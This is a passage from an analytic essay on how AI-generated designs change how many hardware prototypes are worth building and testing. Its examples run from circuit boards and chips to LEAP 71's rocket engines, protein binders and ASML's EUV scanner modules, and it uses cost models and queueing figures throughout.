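The models differ on whether the first round should be the largest. In an earlier example of Scherer's, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the experimenter wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects. Early rounds are small because a success would save the cost of all the later ones, and the last rounds are large because the deadline is near. Loch and colleagues' model has no deadline but includes a cost for each round of delay, so its rounds shrink. A lithography company that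 has promised a machine by a certain date is closer to Scherer's example, though Scherer adds that modest departures from the cheapest schedule add little to the cost.

### What a test teaches about the next design

In Loch and colleagues' model and in Scherer's, a failed test only rules out one design. But a failure can also show how to improve the next design, as in the example of the stretching glue.

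How much this helps depends on what Loch and colleagues describe as the landscape of solutions, meaning how performance varies across designs. If performance changes gradually from one design to the next, like height on a smooth hill, each result helps testers choose a better design. If only one design is correct and all the others fail equally, a failure doesn't help them decide what to test next. Loch and colleagues suggest this is why engineers tend to test one design after another on well-understood problems, while drug researchers facing a poorly understood disease test many compounds at once.

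Suppose the 20 mounts differ only in flexure thickness, and each test shows whether the best thickness is higher or lower. The maker can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes at most five tests and 3.7 on average. At the original costs of $500,000 per mount and $1 million per round, this search costs about $5.6 million, compared with $8.5 million when a failure doesn't show which way to adjust the design. Testing four evenly spaced thicknesses at once, then all the remaining ones in the range where the results place the best thickness, is slightly cheaper. It takes 6.6 mounts and 1.8 rounds on average and costs $5.1 million. Learning from failures cuts the first round from eight mounts to four in this case, but some parallel testing still saves money because each round of delay costs as much as two mounts.

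However, faster redesign can also justify fewer rounds. In a simple version of the model in *Sequential Testing in Product Development* (Thomke and Bell, 2001), the best number of tests is the square root of the avoidable cost divided by the cost of a test. The avoidable cost is what the maker would lose by finding problems late, when they are expensive to fix. If that is $8 million and a test costs $500,000, the maker should test four times. If AI reduces the avoidable cost to $2 million by making late changes easier, the maker should test twice. But redrawing a part with AI doesn't replace the copies the maker has already produced, so much of the avoidable cost in hardware is likely to remain.

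Thomke and Bell also argue that a few accurate tests are the better use of the money when each test refines the previous one, but that more numerous, rougher tests may be better when the tests reveal separate problems. A mount maker could therefore use cheap bench tests to look for loose sensors, cracked joints and weak flexures, and save the vacuum chamber for measuring drift.

### When test results are unreliable

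Real tests can pass a bad design or fail a good one. Suppose the test used on each of the 20 mounts is right 80% of the time. If a mount passes, its chance of being the best rises from 5% to only 17%, because most passes are mistakes. The maker therefore has to retest the mounts that pass. If it needs three tests of each mount to be reasonably sure, its single chamber can handle about six mounts a year instead of 17.

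In a 1999 working paper, an earlier version of the 2001 article, Loch and colleagues concluded that unreliable tests make parallel testing more attractive, since they force the engineer to go through more rounds, each with its own delay. In the published article, they concluded that unreliable tests make it less attractive. The proof in the working paper's appendix already supported the later conclusion, because it showed that the best number of tests per round rises with their accuracy. An inaccurate test costs as much as an accurate one but removes less uncertainty, so the last few tests in a large round are no longer worth their cost. For the mount maker, poor measurements are therefore a reason to improve the instruments before building more variants.

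Bhaskaran and Erat (2025), in *Optimal Prototyping with Noisy Measurements*, study a firm that tests prototypes one after another with cheap, imprecise evaluations. They show that the firm may do best to launch a prototype that didn't get the best evaluation. This can happen when the firm had good reason to expect more from that prototype before testing. For example, a mount based on a proven design might have an expected drift of 0.6 nanometres and a measured drift of 0.5, while an unusual mount has an expected drift of 0.9 and a measured drift of 0.45. If the firm trusts the test and its prior expectation equally, it estimates a drift of 0.55 for the proven design and about 0.68 for the unusual one, so it should choose the proven design despite the worse test result.

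Bhaskaran and Erat also find that precise measurements are most valuable when a firm starts out moderately uncertain about how its prototypes will perform. A firm that is almost sure learns little from any test. If a firm is very unsure, its prototypes may differ so much that a rough test can tell them apart. Cheap AI designs that have all passed the same good simulation probably fall in between, since they are close in quality but the maker can't tell which is best. Building many of them would then require both more tests and more precise ones.

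### Whether automation could remove the limit

Supporters of building more prototypes can reply that makers can expand their evaluation capacity by buying more chambers and having robots load them at night. In the queueing model above, adding a second chamber to share the work of one that is busy 95% of the time cuts the average wait from 57 weeks to less than a week. Harvard Business Review recommends adding capacity wherever equipment or staff are busy 70% of the time or more. Agrawal and colleagues argue that better AI designs make this investment more worthwhile, because each test is more likely to succeed. They also argue that more testing makes it worthwhile to improve the AI.

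They also describe a "self-driving" laboratory, in which an AI system chooses an experiment, a robot carries it out, and the result updates the AI system before it chooses the next one. In 2023 the Canadian government made one of its largest research grants ever for such laboratories in chemistry and materials science. These laboratories need quick results that improve the AI's predictions. A robot can mix a new compound from liquids already on the shelf, but a mirror mount needs new metal parts, and a light source needs a large vacuum system. Automated machining and assembly would also have to improve before a robot could run the same loop for either.

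Automation also doesn't necessarily favour building more prototypes at a time. A self-driving laboratory may test far more designs in a year than people could, but it tests them one after another, and each builds on the last. Harvard Business Review reports that computer modelling and simulation have already greatly reduced the best batch size for companies that develop physical products.

Robots strengthen the case for testing several designs in parallel mainly where they add test stands without shortening the test. An EUV collector mirror meant to last well over a year has to be tested for that long, however quickly a robot can install it. A maker with one test stand could try only two or three ways of protecting the mirror in four years. With ten stands, it could try ten at once and would have little reason to wait for the first result before starting the others.

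## What AI-designed hardware shows so far

Companies that have built AI-designed hardware have mostly made one version of each device, much as they would with a human design. LEAP 71, which develops rocket engines, has fired more designs, but only about one a month over a year and a half. AI-designed proteins, by contrast, cost so little to make and test that laboratories have tried more than 200 in a single project.

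### Circuit boards and small devices

Anthropic's speakerphone, voice-assistant hub and virtual pet each began with a short request. According to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 turned each request into specifications, circuit diagrams, board layouts, a parts list and firmware (the software that runs on a device's own chips). Diode Computers, a circuit-board company in Brooklyn, assembled the working prototypes under the model's direction.

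Claude fixed some problems before anyone built the boards. The speakerphone's copper tracks were too crowded, so it moved some signals to other pins of a chip. On the hub, it redrew connections that crossed. When a model fixes a fault in the design, there is one less reason to build a second board.

This ability is new. A little over a year earlier, Anthropic found that its models couldn't reliably lay out a circuit board and struggled to design components that fit together. Fable 5.2 scored 69% on an internal test of placing components and routing the connections between them, compared with 25% for the earlier Fable 5.

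All three devices worked, which is a good result, but the sample is small. If each had only a 37% chance of working the first time, all three would still work about one time in 20. Anthropic also chose which devices to attempt, and Diode isn't an independent judge. Ur Rehman, writing for Diode, says the company builds custom boards with AI and worked with Anthropic to find out how good a general-purpose model could become at electrical engineering. Both companies benefit if customers believe such a model can become very good at it. EconoTimes adds that the three builds don't establish whether the devices would last or meet commercial certification standards.

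An outside test from September 2026 gives a more mixed picture. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) reports results from EEBench, a set of electrical engineering tasks for AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, give or take 10 points. Claude Opus 5 did about as well but was slower and cost more. EEBench is independent of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its developers also make Atopile, a code-based circuit board design tool aimed largely at AI agents, so they too benefit if engineers hand this work to AI. Posch reports scores but no results from boards that were built and switched on. Posch also points out that most boards have to cope with unusual conditions, and that several engineers check them independently and test them hard before a production run, all of which is still necessary when the design is cheap.

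OpenAI says its models already help its hardware teams test ideas and iterate faster. IT之家's *OpenAI展示员工“副业”硬件成果* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's announcement, describes hardware that OpenAI staff made as a side project, with drawings after a week and samples after a month. On these rough figures, instant design would make the process about 1.3 times faster if the month includes the week of design, or about 1.2 times faster if the month came after it. OpenAI is also working with the carmaker Mazda on using its models for car design and simulation, where a prototype costs far more than one of a desktop gadget.

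Cheap design can also lead people to start projects that they would otherwise have skipped. *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2* (Svensson, 2026) describes a replacement for a synthesizer module that Svensson wanted but always found out of stock. Svensson asked Claude for a module about six centimetres wide, with a display, a filter and, if possible, a reverb, made from parts that were available to buy. The design was complete after some back and forth. If many people do the same, they will build more prototypes in total, even if each person pursues one design rather than many variants.

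### Chips

A second version of a chip costs much more than a second version of a circuit board because each new chip design normally needs its own set of masks, the patterned plates that a lithography tool uses to print the chip's layers. Developers therefore have a strong reason to use AI to improve one design instead of building several.

OpenAI used its models in this way on Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. In a November 2026 post on chip design, OpenAI reports that the models optimised circuits used in the finished chip. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that the company developed the chip in half the typical time. If AI was the only cause, Amdahl's law implies that the work it sped up normally takes at least half of the schedule, more than the 30% that Duraisamy guessed for commercial aviation. But OpenAI's team might have been faster than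 is typical in the industry even without AI. Roach's article also centres on the views of OpenAI's own head of hardware.

In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) tested how often AI agents can take a chip from a specification to a physical layout. Six agents attempted 24 digital and nine analogue tasks, in 396 runs. Independent software then checked whether each circuit worked correctly and met the physical rules for layout. It also calculated timing and power for the digital circuits and simulated the unwanted electrical effects of the wiring for the analogue ones. 25.0% of the digital designs and 35.2% of the analogue designs passed.

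A design pool can therefore contain far fewer valid designs than its size suggests. If the runs were spread evenly over the tasks, 110 of the 396 designs were valid, or about 28%. Software can remove the invalid ones cheaply. If only 28% of the 1,000 light sources in the earlier example were valid, the best one's expected advantage over an average design, at a fidelity of 0.5, would fall only from $162 million to about $143 million. The number of prototypes worth building would hardly change.

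Two of the failures Wong describes are more worrying for a hardware maker. Agents had trouble repairing faults even after a diagnosis, and they sometimes lost a workable design or improvements they had already made. A maker can solve the problem of lost work by saving every valid version. The trouble with repairs weakens the case for testing a single prototype per round, because that plan relies on AI to turn each failure into a better design quickly.

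The gap between the number of possible designs and the number built is larger for radio chips. At very high frequencies, much of a chip's performance depends on the shapes of small metal structures. Engineers usually start from a familiar shape and adjust it. A Princeton-led team (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a neural network to predict how a structure of almost any shape would behave, then used it to search for shapes that met a target. Their paper, *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives and integrated circuits*, reports that the method produces designs in minutes. The team also had chips made and measured them.

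A grid of 16 by 16 squares, each either metal or empty, allows about 10⁷⁷ patterns. Nobody could build more than a tiny fraction of them, so this kind of design depends almost entirely on how accurately the network predicts a pattern's performance. The network is a surrogate for a slower electromagnetic simulation and has the same weakness as the surrogates for wings and power modules.

### LEAP 71's rocket engines

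LEAP 71, a Dubai company that designs rocket engines with software called Noyron, comes closest to what the "build more" view predicts. According to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*, the company took two engines from initial specifications to firing in less than three weeks. Over the previous 18 months it had fired about one Noyron engine a month, or roughly 18 to 20 in all, and had deliberately made each design different.

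The two latest engines burn methane with liquid oxygen, and each produces about two tonnes of thrust. One has a conventional bell-shaped nozzle, and the other is an aerospike, in which a ring-shaped combustion chamber surrounds a central spike. An aerospike can work well over a wide range of altitudes, but it is very hard to build, and none has yet flown in space. In the terms used for mirror mounts, the two engines are branches based on different shapes, built in parallel.

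The bell-nozzle engine reached its planned pressure and thrust and burned its fuel with more than 93% efficiency. The aerospike also reached its full pressure of 50 bar, but start-up problems limited it to a single firing. *LEAP 71 Successfully Tests Two Fully 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines* reports that the measured temperatures and pressures were within the expected ranges. The software had therefore predicted steady running fairly well, but ignition still caused trouble. LEAP 71 tested an improved ignition system in the same campaign and plans to use it in later tests.

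LEAP 71 calls Noyron a "Large Computational Engineering Model", but it is a program that combines physics, engineering rules and manufacturing limits, not a language model. 3D Printing Industry reports that Noyron designed the engines without direct human input, but people first had to put the engineering knowledge into the program. A rule-based program needs new rules before it can design a new kind of machine, whereas Claude and GPT-6 Astra, which learned from large amounts of text and other data, can attempt devices as different as a speakerphone and a synthesizer.

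The difference affects how prototypes fail. A wrong cooling rule in Noyron can cause a common-mode failure, affecting every engine that depends on the rule, but engineers can look for the rule and correct it for every later engine. If a language model keeps choosing a poor adhesive, engineers have no single line to rewrite. LEAP 71's record is good evidence about what happens when complete engine designs become cheap, but it isn't evidence that a language model could design the engines.

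### What set the pace of the engine tests

Noyron's speed almost certainly didn't limit LEAP 71 to one engine a month. Even if the software took a whole day to design an engine, it could design 28 in the four weeks between firings. Neither article on the tests explains the pace, but their details help narrow down the causes.

Printing was probably not the main limit on how many engines of this size LEAP 71 fired. Aconity3D, a German company, printed both methane engines in a copper alloy within the three-week campaign. At that pace, LEAP 71 would have fired about 52 engines in 18 months, more than twice as many as it did. However, the earlier engines may have taken longer, and an outside supplier has other customers.

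LEAP 71's need to learn from each test probably affected which engines it built more than how often it fired them. The company varied its designs to find the limits of Noyron's physics, and it feeds the results back into the software. Lin Kayser, its co-founder, says the firings produce data that "can only be obtained in the real world". But LEAP 71 tested a bell nozzle and an aerospike in the same campaign, so it did not have to learn from one engine before designing the next.

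Test-stand time and money are therefore the most likely limits. A stand for methane engines needs cryogenic fuel, instruments and a trained crew. Firing two engines and trying a new ignition system in one campaign makes sense if stand time is expensive or hard to book. Neither article gives the price of an engine or a firing, so it isn't clear whether expense or availability matters more, and the two overlap because more money would buy more stand time.

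LEAP 71's next engines should provide better evidence. The company tested kerosene engines with thrusts of 1.5 to 7.5 kilonewtons before it tested its two 20-kilonewton methane engines. It planned to reach 200 kilonewtons in 2026, and is working on engines of up to 2,000 kilonewtons that need some of the world's largest metal printers. Noyron should produce a large design for almost the same cost as a small one, so if the company builds fewer variants of its large engines, the cause will be the cost of printing and testing.

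LEAP 71 also has a reason to build prototypes that the mirror-mount maker lacks, because it can use the data from every engine to improve the software behind all its future designs. If each test teaches it something worth L, one more prototype is worth β/n + L instead of β/n, and the best number becomes

n* = β / (c − L)

With the mount's figures, β was $2 million and c was $500,000, so n* was four. If each test also produced lasting knowledge worth L = $250,000, n* would be eight. If L were as large as c, the maker should build as many prototypes as it could test. In practice, L falls as more tests are run, and it falls fastest when the prototypes are alike, because the second test mostly repeats what the first one taught. LEAP 71 therefore has a good reason to make every engine different.

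### Proteins, where tests are cheap

Anthropic's protein project shows how much the number of prototypes can rise when each one is cheap. Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to design minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target, against scorpion venom toxins. Anthropic and Citrini Research, an investment research firm, wrote the model's one prompt and four follow-ups together. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience then tested 211 designs for binding.

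Laboratories can produce that many proteins because the steps are the same for each one. They order DNA that encodes the design, use it to make the protein and measure whether the protein sticks to its target. They don't have to machine new parts or align an assembly.

Large batches are especially useful when each design is unlikely to work. If only one protein in a hundred binds, testing 211 gives an 88% chance of finding at least one binder, while testing five gives a 5% chance. If half of them bind, five tests would almost certainly find one, and the remaining tests would mainly help find the strongest binder.

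Even with proteins, only the first stage of testing is this cheap. A protein that binds to a toxin in a laboratory may not protect an animal from it, and animal tests cost far more per candidate. A drug developer might therefore test 200 proteins for binding and only a few of them in animals, much as DuPont chose five of its 81 polyamides.

### How many designs were built

The table brings the cases together. Dashes mark missing figures.

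| Case | Design time | Designs generated | Number built | Test | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three devices | – | – | 3, one of each | Diode assembled and ran them | No circuit faults |
| OpenAI staff side project | About a week | – | Samples after a month | – | – |
| EEBench circuit boards | – | – | None reported | Benchmark tasks | Astra scored 69.3% |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño chip | Half the typical time for the whole project | – | – | – | – |
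| IC-Atlas chip layouts | – | 396 final designs | None reported | Software checks | 75.0% of digital and 64.8% of analogue designs |
| Princeton radio chips | Minutes | – | Selected designs | Electrical measurements | – |
| LEAP 71's methane engines | Under three weeks, including printing and firing | – | 2 | Firing on a test stand | Aerospike start-up |
| LEAP 71's engines over 18 months | – | – | About 18 to 20 | Firing on a test stand | – |
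| Anthropic's protein binders | – | – | 211 | Binding tests by two companies | – |

The table doesn't have enough data to calculate a useful ratio of designs generated to designs built. IC-Atlas reports a count of designs but no fabricated chips, and the cases with fabricated devices lack a count of designs. For example, Anthropic may have built the only speakerphone design it generated, or it may have generated 100 and built the best one. In the second case, the success would be due mostly to screening, so it would be weaker evidence of the average quality of Claude's designs.

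The ratio is also hard to define. When Claude moved signals to different pins on the speakerphone, the change could count as a revision of one design or as a second design. A search for radio chips may score a huge number of shapes that differ by a single square of metal. Developers could report ratios of a million to one while considering only a few real alternatives. The number of different prototypes they pay to build and test is easier to interpret, and for most of the devices in the table it is one or two at a time.

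### Whether physical work is now the harder part

Keil bases the "bottleneck" view on the information engineers lose when they turn a drawing into a physical object, and again when they turn measurements of the object back into data. To test the models of the time, Keil asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 to help build an interactive desk lamp, and concluded that they were not quite ready for serious hardware engineering on their own. Anthropic published its three devices, designed by the newer Fable 5.2, about three weeks after Keil's essay.

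The venture capital firm a16z published the essay and invests in manufacturers, including Hadrian, whose factory appears in one of the essay's photographs. Those investments look better if manufacturing is the scarce skill. Diode has a similar interest because it sells manufacturing as well as design. AI developers have the opposite interest, because their products look more valuable if a good design is most of what a customer needs.

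Some of the best support for Keil comes from companies with the opposite interest. OpenAI's side project took a week to draw and a month to reach samples, and LEAP 71 test-fires far fewer engines than its software could design. But these cases show only that physical work takes longer than design, and a maker can still pursue several design branches at once.

### Fewer prototypes per project, but perhaps more projects

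None of these cases compares the same team with and without AI-generated designs. A fair comparison would give two similar teams the same budget and test equipment, let only one use AI, and count how many variants each chose to build. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether LEAP 71 would have fired fewer engines with human designers, or whether Anthropic would have built more speakerphones if Claude's first had been worse.

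AI has made designs both cheaper and more likely to work first time, and the comparison would also have to separate these two effects. Cheaper designs favour building more prototypes at once, but a higher chance of success can favour building fewer. In the earlier example of a $100 million light source and $20 million prototypes, a second prototype built at the same time is worth its cost when the chance of success is between about 28% and 72%. If free design cuts the cost of each prototype to $14 million, that range widens to between about 17% and 83%. But if the same AI raises the chance of success to 90%, the maker should build only one.

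Josefine Lissner, LEAP 71's chief executive, says that Noyron now produces "first-time-right" kerosene engines and that she expects it to do the same for methane soon. If that is correct, a customer who wants one kerosene engine needs only one prototype. LEAP 71 has a commercial reason to make this claim, but any maker whose designs become reliable would need fewer prototypes for each product.

The total number of prototypes can still rise if people start more projects. A team that builds one prototype at a time until one works needs 2.5 on average if each has a 40% chance of working, and 1.1 if each has a 90% chance. An increase from 40% to 90% would therefore require about 2.25 times as many projects to keep the total the same. That much growth seems quite plausible for synthesizers and other small electronics, where most people who wanted a good design previously couldn't get one. It is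 much less plausible for expensive machines with few buyers.

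## Which parts of a chipmaking tool are worth building in many versions

A complete EUV lithography machine, or scanner, costs hundreds of millions of euros, but its maker can try a second version of a mirror mount without building a second scanner. The number of versions of a part worth building depends mostly on how much of the scanner must be working to test it.

### The main modules

A scanner reflects light off a mask to project a much smaller copy of the mask's pattern onto a wafer, the silicon disc that a chipmaker later cuts into chips. Five modules carry out most of this process.

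| Module | What it does | What it needs before a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Hits 50,000 tin droplets a second with laser pulses, making plasma that gives off EUV light | A full-size vacuum vessel, a powerful laser and a droplet generator |
| Optics | Mirrors that carry the light to the mask and focus the pattern on the wafer | Finished, coated mirrors and an instrument accurate enough to measure them |
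| Stages | Move the mask and the wafer | Motors, position sensors and, for the final tests, a vacuum |
| Vacuum system | Removes the air and keeps vapours away from the mirrors | A chamber containing the real materials |
| Control | Corrects position, focus and the effects of heat | A simulated scanner at first, then a real one |

A small model is little help in testing some parts of a chipmaking tool. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history of the technology, reports that the light source took longer to develop than ASML expected, and that the main difficulty was reaching 250 watts in a full-size vessel.

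About 80% of ASML's bill of materials comes from suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. ZEISS supplies the scanner's mirrors and TRUMPF the lasers. Building a second version of a module therefore takes up capacity at another company, which may have little to spare. The blog longform.social reports that ASML had lent ZEISS €1.9 billion by the end of 2025 to pay for factories and equipment.

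Engineers can test many modules separately at first. *Integration and test sequencing for complex systems* (de Jong, Mestrom and colleagues, 2009) points out that once they start assembling a scanner, the tests they can run depend on which modules they have already installed. Engineers can measure how steadily a new wafer stage moves on a separate stand, but to find out how well it prints, they also need a light source, mirrors and a mask.

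### What one more version costs

Components such as circuit boards, sensors and mirror mounts are the cheapest parts to vary. Slides from VDL TBP (2022), an electronics manufacturer, put the one-off cost of preparing an example circuit board for volume production at €2,200 with no testing and about €31,000 with the most thorough tests, which reduce undetected faulty boards from 7% to 0.05%. This cost would recur for each new variant but not for extra copies. A few prototypes don't need a full production test, so €50,000 is probably a generous allowance for building one more variant of a board and testing it on a bench.

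A complete scanner is at the other extreme. ASML's newest scanners, called High-NA, have a numerical aperture of 0.55. ASML sold two in 2024 and four in 2025, and its revenue from them rose by €0.7 billion, which implies a price of about €350 million each. heise online's *Lithography systems* gives the same figure, and €170 million to €200 million for a standard EUV scanner. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts the price of a High-NA scanner at about $380 million, and DIGITIMES, citing Reuters, puts it at up to $400 million.

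ASML's gross margin across all products was 52.8% in 2025, and ASML says that High-NA machines pulled the margin down. The High-NA scanner therefore costs more than about €165 million to make, and less than its €350 million price unless ASML sells it at a loss. If the five modules shared this cost equally, each would cost between €33 million and €70 million. The mirrors surely cost more than the control electronics, but €50 million is a reasonable round number for a module.

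The next table shows how large β, the spread in profit between designs, must be for the rule n* = β/c to give two variants, and compares this with ASML's EUV sales. ASML sold 48 EUV scanners in 2025, for at least €8 billion at heise online's prices.

| Level | Cost of one more variant (c) | Time to build | Main test | β at which n* is two | Share of a year's EUV sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | €50,000 | Weeks | On a bench | €100,000 | 0.001% |
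| Module | €50 million | Probably months to years | On a purpose-built stand | €100 million | 1% |
| Complete scanner | €350 million | Six months for assembly at the customer's site alone | Printing wafers for years | €700 million | 9% |

The scanner row uses the price because ASML may lose a sale when it keeps a machine for testing. The assembly time comes from Tom's Hardware, which reports that a High-NA scanner arrives in 250 crates and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble.

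Several versions of a circuit board are worth trying even if the choice between them would affect profit only very slightly. Two versions of a module are worth building if the choice between them could plausibly change the scanner's price by about one percent, as the choice between two light sources might. Two complete scanners are worth building only if the designs would differ in value by hundreds of millions of euros. That is possible for a product with billions in yearly sales, so the rule alone doesn't rule out a second scanner.

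But €350 million buys one more machine that suppliers already know how to make. A really different scanner also needs its own production equipment. According to Hofman, ASML and its partners needed a new way to make the High-NA mirrors as well as the new measuring instrument. If a second design cost €2 billion including such equipment, β would have to reach €4 billion, about half a year's EUV sales, for n* to be two.

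Varying modules is also a better use of the same hardware. Suppose a scanner has five modules whose effects on its value add up, and each effect has a standard deviation of σ. If the maker builds two complete scanners with different modules and keeps the better one, it gains 0.56 × √5 σ on average, or about 1.3σ. If it tests the same ten modules separately and puts the better one of each pair into a single scanner, it gains 5 × 0.56σ on average, or about 2.8σ. Choosing between complete scanners gains less because the rejected scanner usually contains the better module from some pairs.

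### Where the test happens

Testing a part on a scanner can cost far more than building it. If a €350 million scanner has a useful life of ten years, each day on it costs about €96,000, before staff and electricity. A circuit board that needs a week on the scanner therefore costs about €670,000 in machine time, on top of the €50,000 to build it and test it on a bench. If 28 variants of the board were worth building with bench tests alone, only two would be worth building when each also needs a week on the scanner.

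As with the vacuum chamber for mirror mounts, the maker should save the scanner for the few variants that do best on a bench.

### How many scanners ASML has built

ASML has built only a few machines at the start of each EUV generation.

| Generation | First shipped | Number of early machines | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha demo tools, for research | 2006 | 2 | Research centres in Leuven, Belgium, and Albany, New York |
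| NXE:3100, pre-production | 2010 | 6 | Customers, beginning with Samsung |
| EXE:5000, the first High-NA scanners | 2023 | 5 | Two to Intel, one each to TSMC and Samsung, and one to a laboratory that ASML runs with the research centre imec |

ASML called the alpha tools research systems when it shipped them. *EUV lithography at chipmakers has started* (Wagner, Bacelar and colleagues, 2011) reports that the two machines had been used since 2006 to develop the printing process and check early chips. The NXE:3100 count is less certain. Hofman mentions one machine in 2010 and "six more systems" later, but Semiconductor Digest reported a plan for six and WikiChip counts six in total, so six is more likely than seven. The High-NA count comes from Bits&Chips' *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*, published in July 2025. By then, ASML had also shipped one scanner of the next version.

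None of these accounts mentions rival designs within a generation, so the machines appear to have been copies. ASML had two, six and five prototypes but only one branch each time, in the sense used for mirror mounts. Customer demand may explain the numbers better than a wish to compare designs. In 2008, two years before the first NXE:3100 shipped, ASML already had orders for five of its next-generation machines (ASML, 2008).

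Those orders also mean ASML didn't have to pay the full cost of its early machines. Customers bought the first High-NA scanners for their own research, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help fund ASML's EUV research for five years. This lowers c for ASML, but it probably encourages ASML to build copies rather than variants, because a chipmaker that pays €350 million for a research machine will want the design it expects to use later in production.

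Copies of a machine help engineers find faults that appear only after long use. According to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, ten High-NA scanners were running at four customers in 2026, and ASML was shipping or installing three more. By mid-July the machines had exposed more than 1.35 million wafers, which gave ASML more data for finding reliability problems. It aimed to have the scanners available 90% of the time by the end of the year, three years after it shipped the first one.

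Chipmakers also need time to learn to use a new scanner. Intel and ASML finished installing the first High-NA machine at Intel's Oregon research site in 2024. In 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* announced that Intel had qualified High-NA printing for selected layers of its 18A chips. A second scanner design would have needed much of this work too.

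Before ASML committed to a design, researchers considered beams of electrons and ions as alternatives to EUV light. ASML also worked with several possible suppliers of light sources in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, then chose one. This fits the expected pattern, in which developers try several candidates for an uncertain module but build only one version of the complete scanner.

ASML has since improved its scanners mostly one version at a time, by changing modules. The second High-NA model has a better light source and better mirrors, and prints 60% more wafers an hour than the first. The latest standard EUV scanner prints 37% more wafers an hour than its predecessor, after changes that included a stronger light source and faster wafer stages. ASML can fit some of these improvements to machines that customers already own.

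### How much of the cost is design

ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, up from €2.0 billion in 2019. An extra High-NA scanner, at €350 million, would take about 7% of the 2025 budget. Neither ASML's *Strategic report* nor the press reports of scanner prices separate the cost of designing a machine from that of building and testing prototypes, so the design share has to be estimated.

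Judging by staff numbers, design accounts for roughly 15% to 40% of ASML's research and development budget. ASML has more than 16,000 research and development employees. If each costs €100,000 to €150,000 a year, together they cost between €1.6 billion and €2.4 billion, or about 34% to 51% of the budget. The estimate assumes that they spend between half and three-quarters of their time on design. The share for an EUV scanner could lie outside this range, because the budget also covers older kinds of scanner, inspection machines and software, and leaves out design work that suppliers pay for themselves.

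If design accounts for 15% to 40% of the cost of each version, making design free multiplies n*, the number of versions worth building, by 1.2 to 1.7. A maker that was building ten versions of a circuit board might build 12 to 17, and a maker that was building two versions of a light source might build a third, but it would still build only one complete scanner.

The time saved may matter more than the money. *Test sequencing in complex manufacturing systems*, a 2008 paper, reports that testing a machine such as an ASML scanner takes up to 45% of its development time. If testing still takes 45% and AI did everything else instantly, ASML would develop a scanner about 2.2 times as fast. ASML already uses AI to bring products to market sooner, and in 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, whose models can help write software for ASML's machines.

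### Why modules save tests

Testing parts separately, as in the mirror-mount example, works best in a *modular* product, where each part does its own job without affecting the others. The 1999 working paper by Loch and colleagues compares testing costs for modular products, products in which each part depends on the one before it, and products in which every part affects every other.

Suppose a scanner has five modules, each with four candidates, only one of which is right. Each test costs €1 million, and each round of testing adds €10 million in delay costs. The table shows the expected cost with the best testing plan.

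| How the modules depend on each other | Possible candidates to test | Rounds | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works independently | 20 modules | 1 | €30 million |
| Each depends on the one before | 20 modules | 5 | €70 million |
| Every module affects every other | 1,024 combinations | About 5 on average, at most 14 | About €612 million |

Adding modules makes the difference larger. Loch and colleagues show that testing cost grows more slowly than the number of parts in a modular product, in proportion to that number when the parts depend on each other in a chain, and exponentially when all the parts affect each other. The €612 million is also an underestimate for a scanner, because it is based on a complete combination costing no more to test than one module.

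A real scanner is partly modular. Engineers can measure a mirror's shape without a light source and check a laser without a wafer stage. The control software depends on the stages, but engineers can settle much of a stage's design before they finish the software. Printing a pattern in the right place depends on every module, just as drift depends on every part of a mirror mount, so engineers can't verify it by testing the modules separately.

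### Heat, contamination and vibration

Heat spreads from module to module. In April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, four times as powerful as the 250-watt source that made EUV practical for factories. If the mirrors absorb the same share of the light as before, they will take in four times as much heat and bend more. The new source could pass every test when tested on its own and still make the scanner print less accurately. According to ASML, a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter a great deal at nanometre accuracy.

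ASML's software corrects for some of this. Bits&Chips' *ASML's MBSE journey from local optimization to system-level insight* describes how the company predicts the heating of the lens, mask and wafer, then adjusts the lens and stages to compensate. The correction lets a scanner tolerate more heat, but it also makes the modules more dependent on each other, so engineers who change the light source may have to retune the software that moves the stages.

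Contamination spreads through the vacuum. Many materials release small amounts of vapour there, which limited the materials ASML could use and changed how it had to clean them. An adhesive in a stage may hold well but release a vapour that dulls the mirrors, which a mechanical test of the stage would not reveal. If the light bounces off ten mirrors and each reflects 1% less than before, the wafer receives almost 10% less light.

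Vibration is harder to contain because the modules share a structure. A faster wafer stage pushes harder against its supports each time it changes direction, and this may tilt a mirror that must hold its angle to within a nanoradian. A faster stage can therefore make the whole scanner worse unless engineers also change the supports or the control software.

These effects justify trying more than one module in a working scanner, but they also make each trial expensive. Developers can run some of the tests in an older scanner. *System Integration How-To* (Muller, 2025) shows how to test a new subsystem inside an existing machine or connect it to a simulated one. ASML designed its High-NA scanners to share as much as possible with its standard EUV scanners, and it hopes to have one common platform in the early 2030s. A new stage that fits an existing scanner costs much less to test than one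 that needs a new scanner.

Buying more scanners just for testing is harder to justify. *Integration and test strategies for semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2006) says that cost had already made it impossible simply to add more test resources. Faster redesign helps, but *Test automation in the alpha test of wafer scanners* (2005) finds that installing fixes during a test phase can introduce new faults as well as prevent some later failures. If an AI system produced a fix every hour, engineers sharing one machine might not know which change had caused the latest problem.

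### Trying new settings on an existing tool

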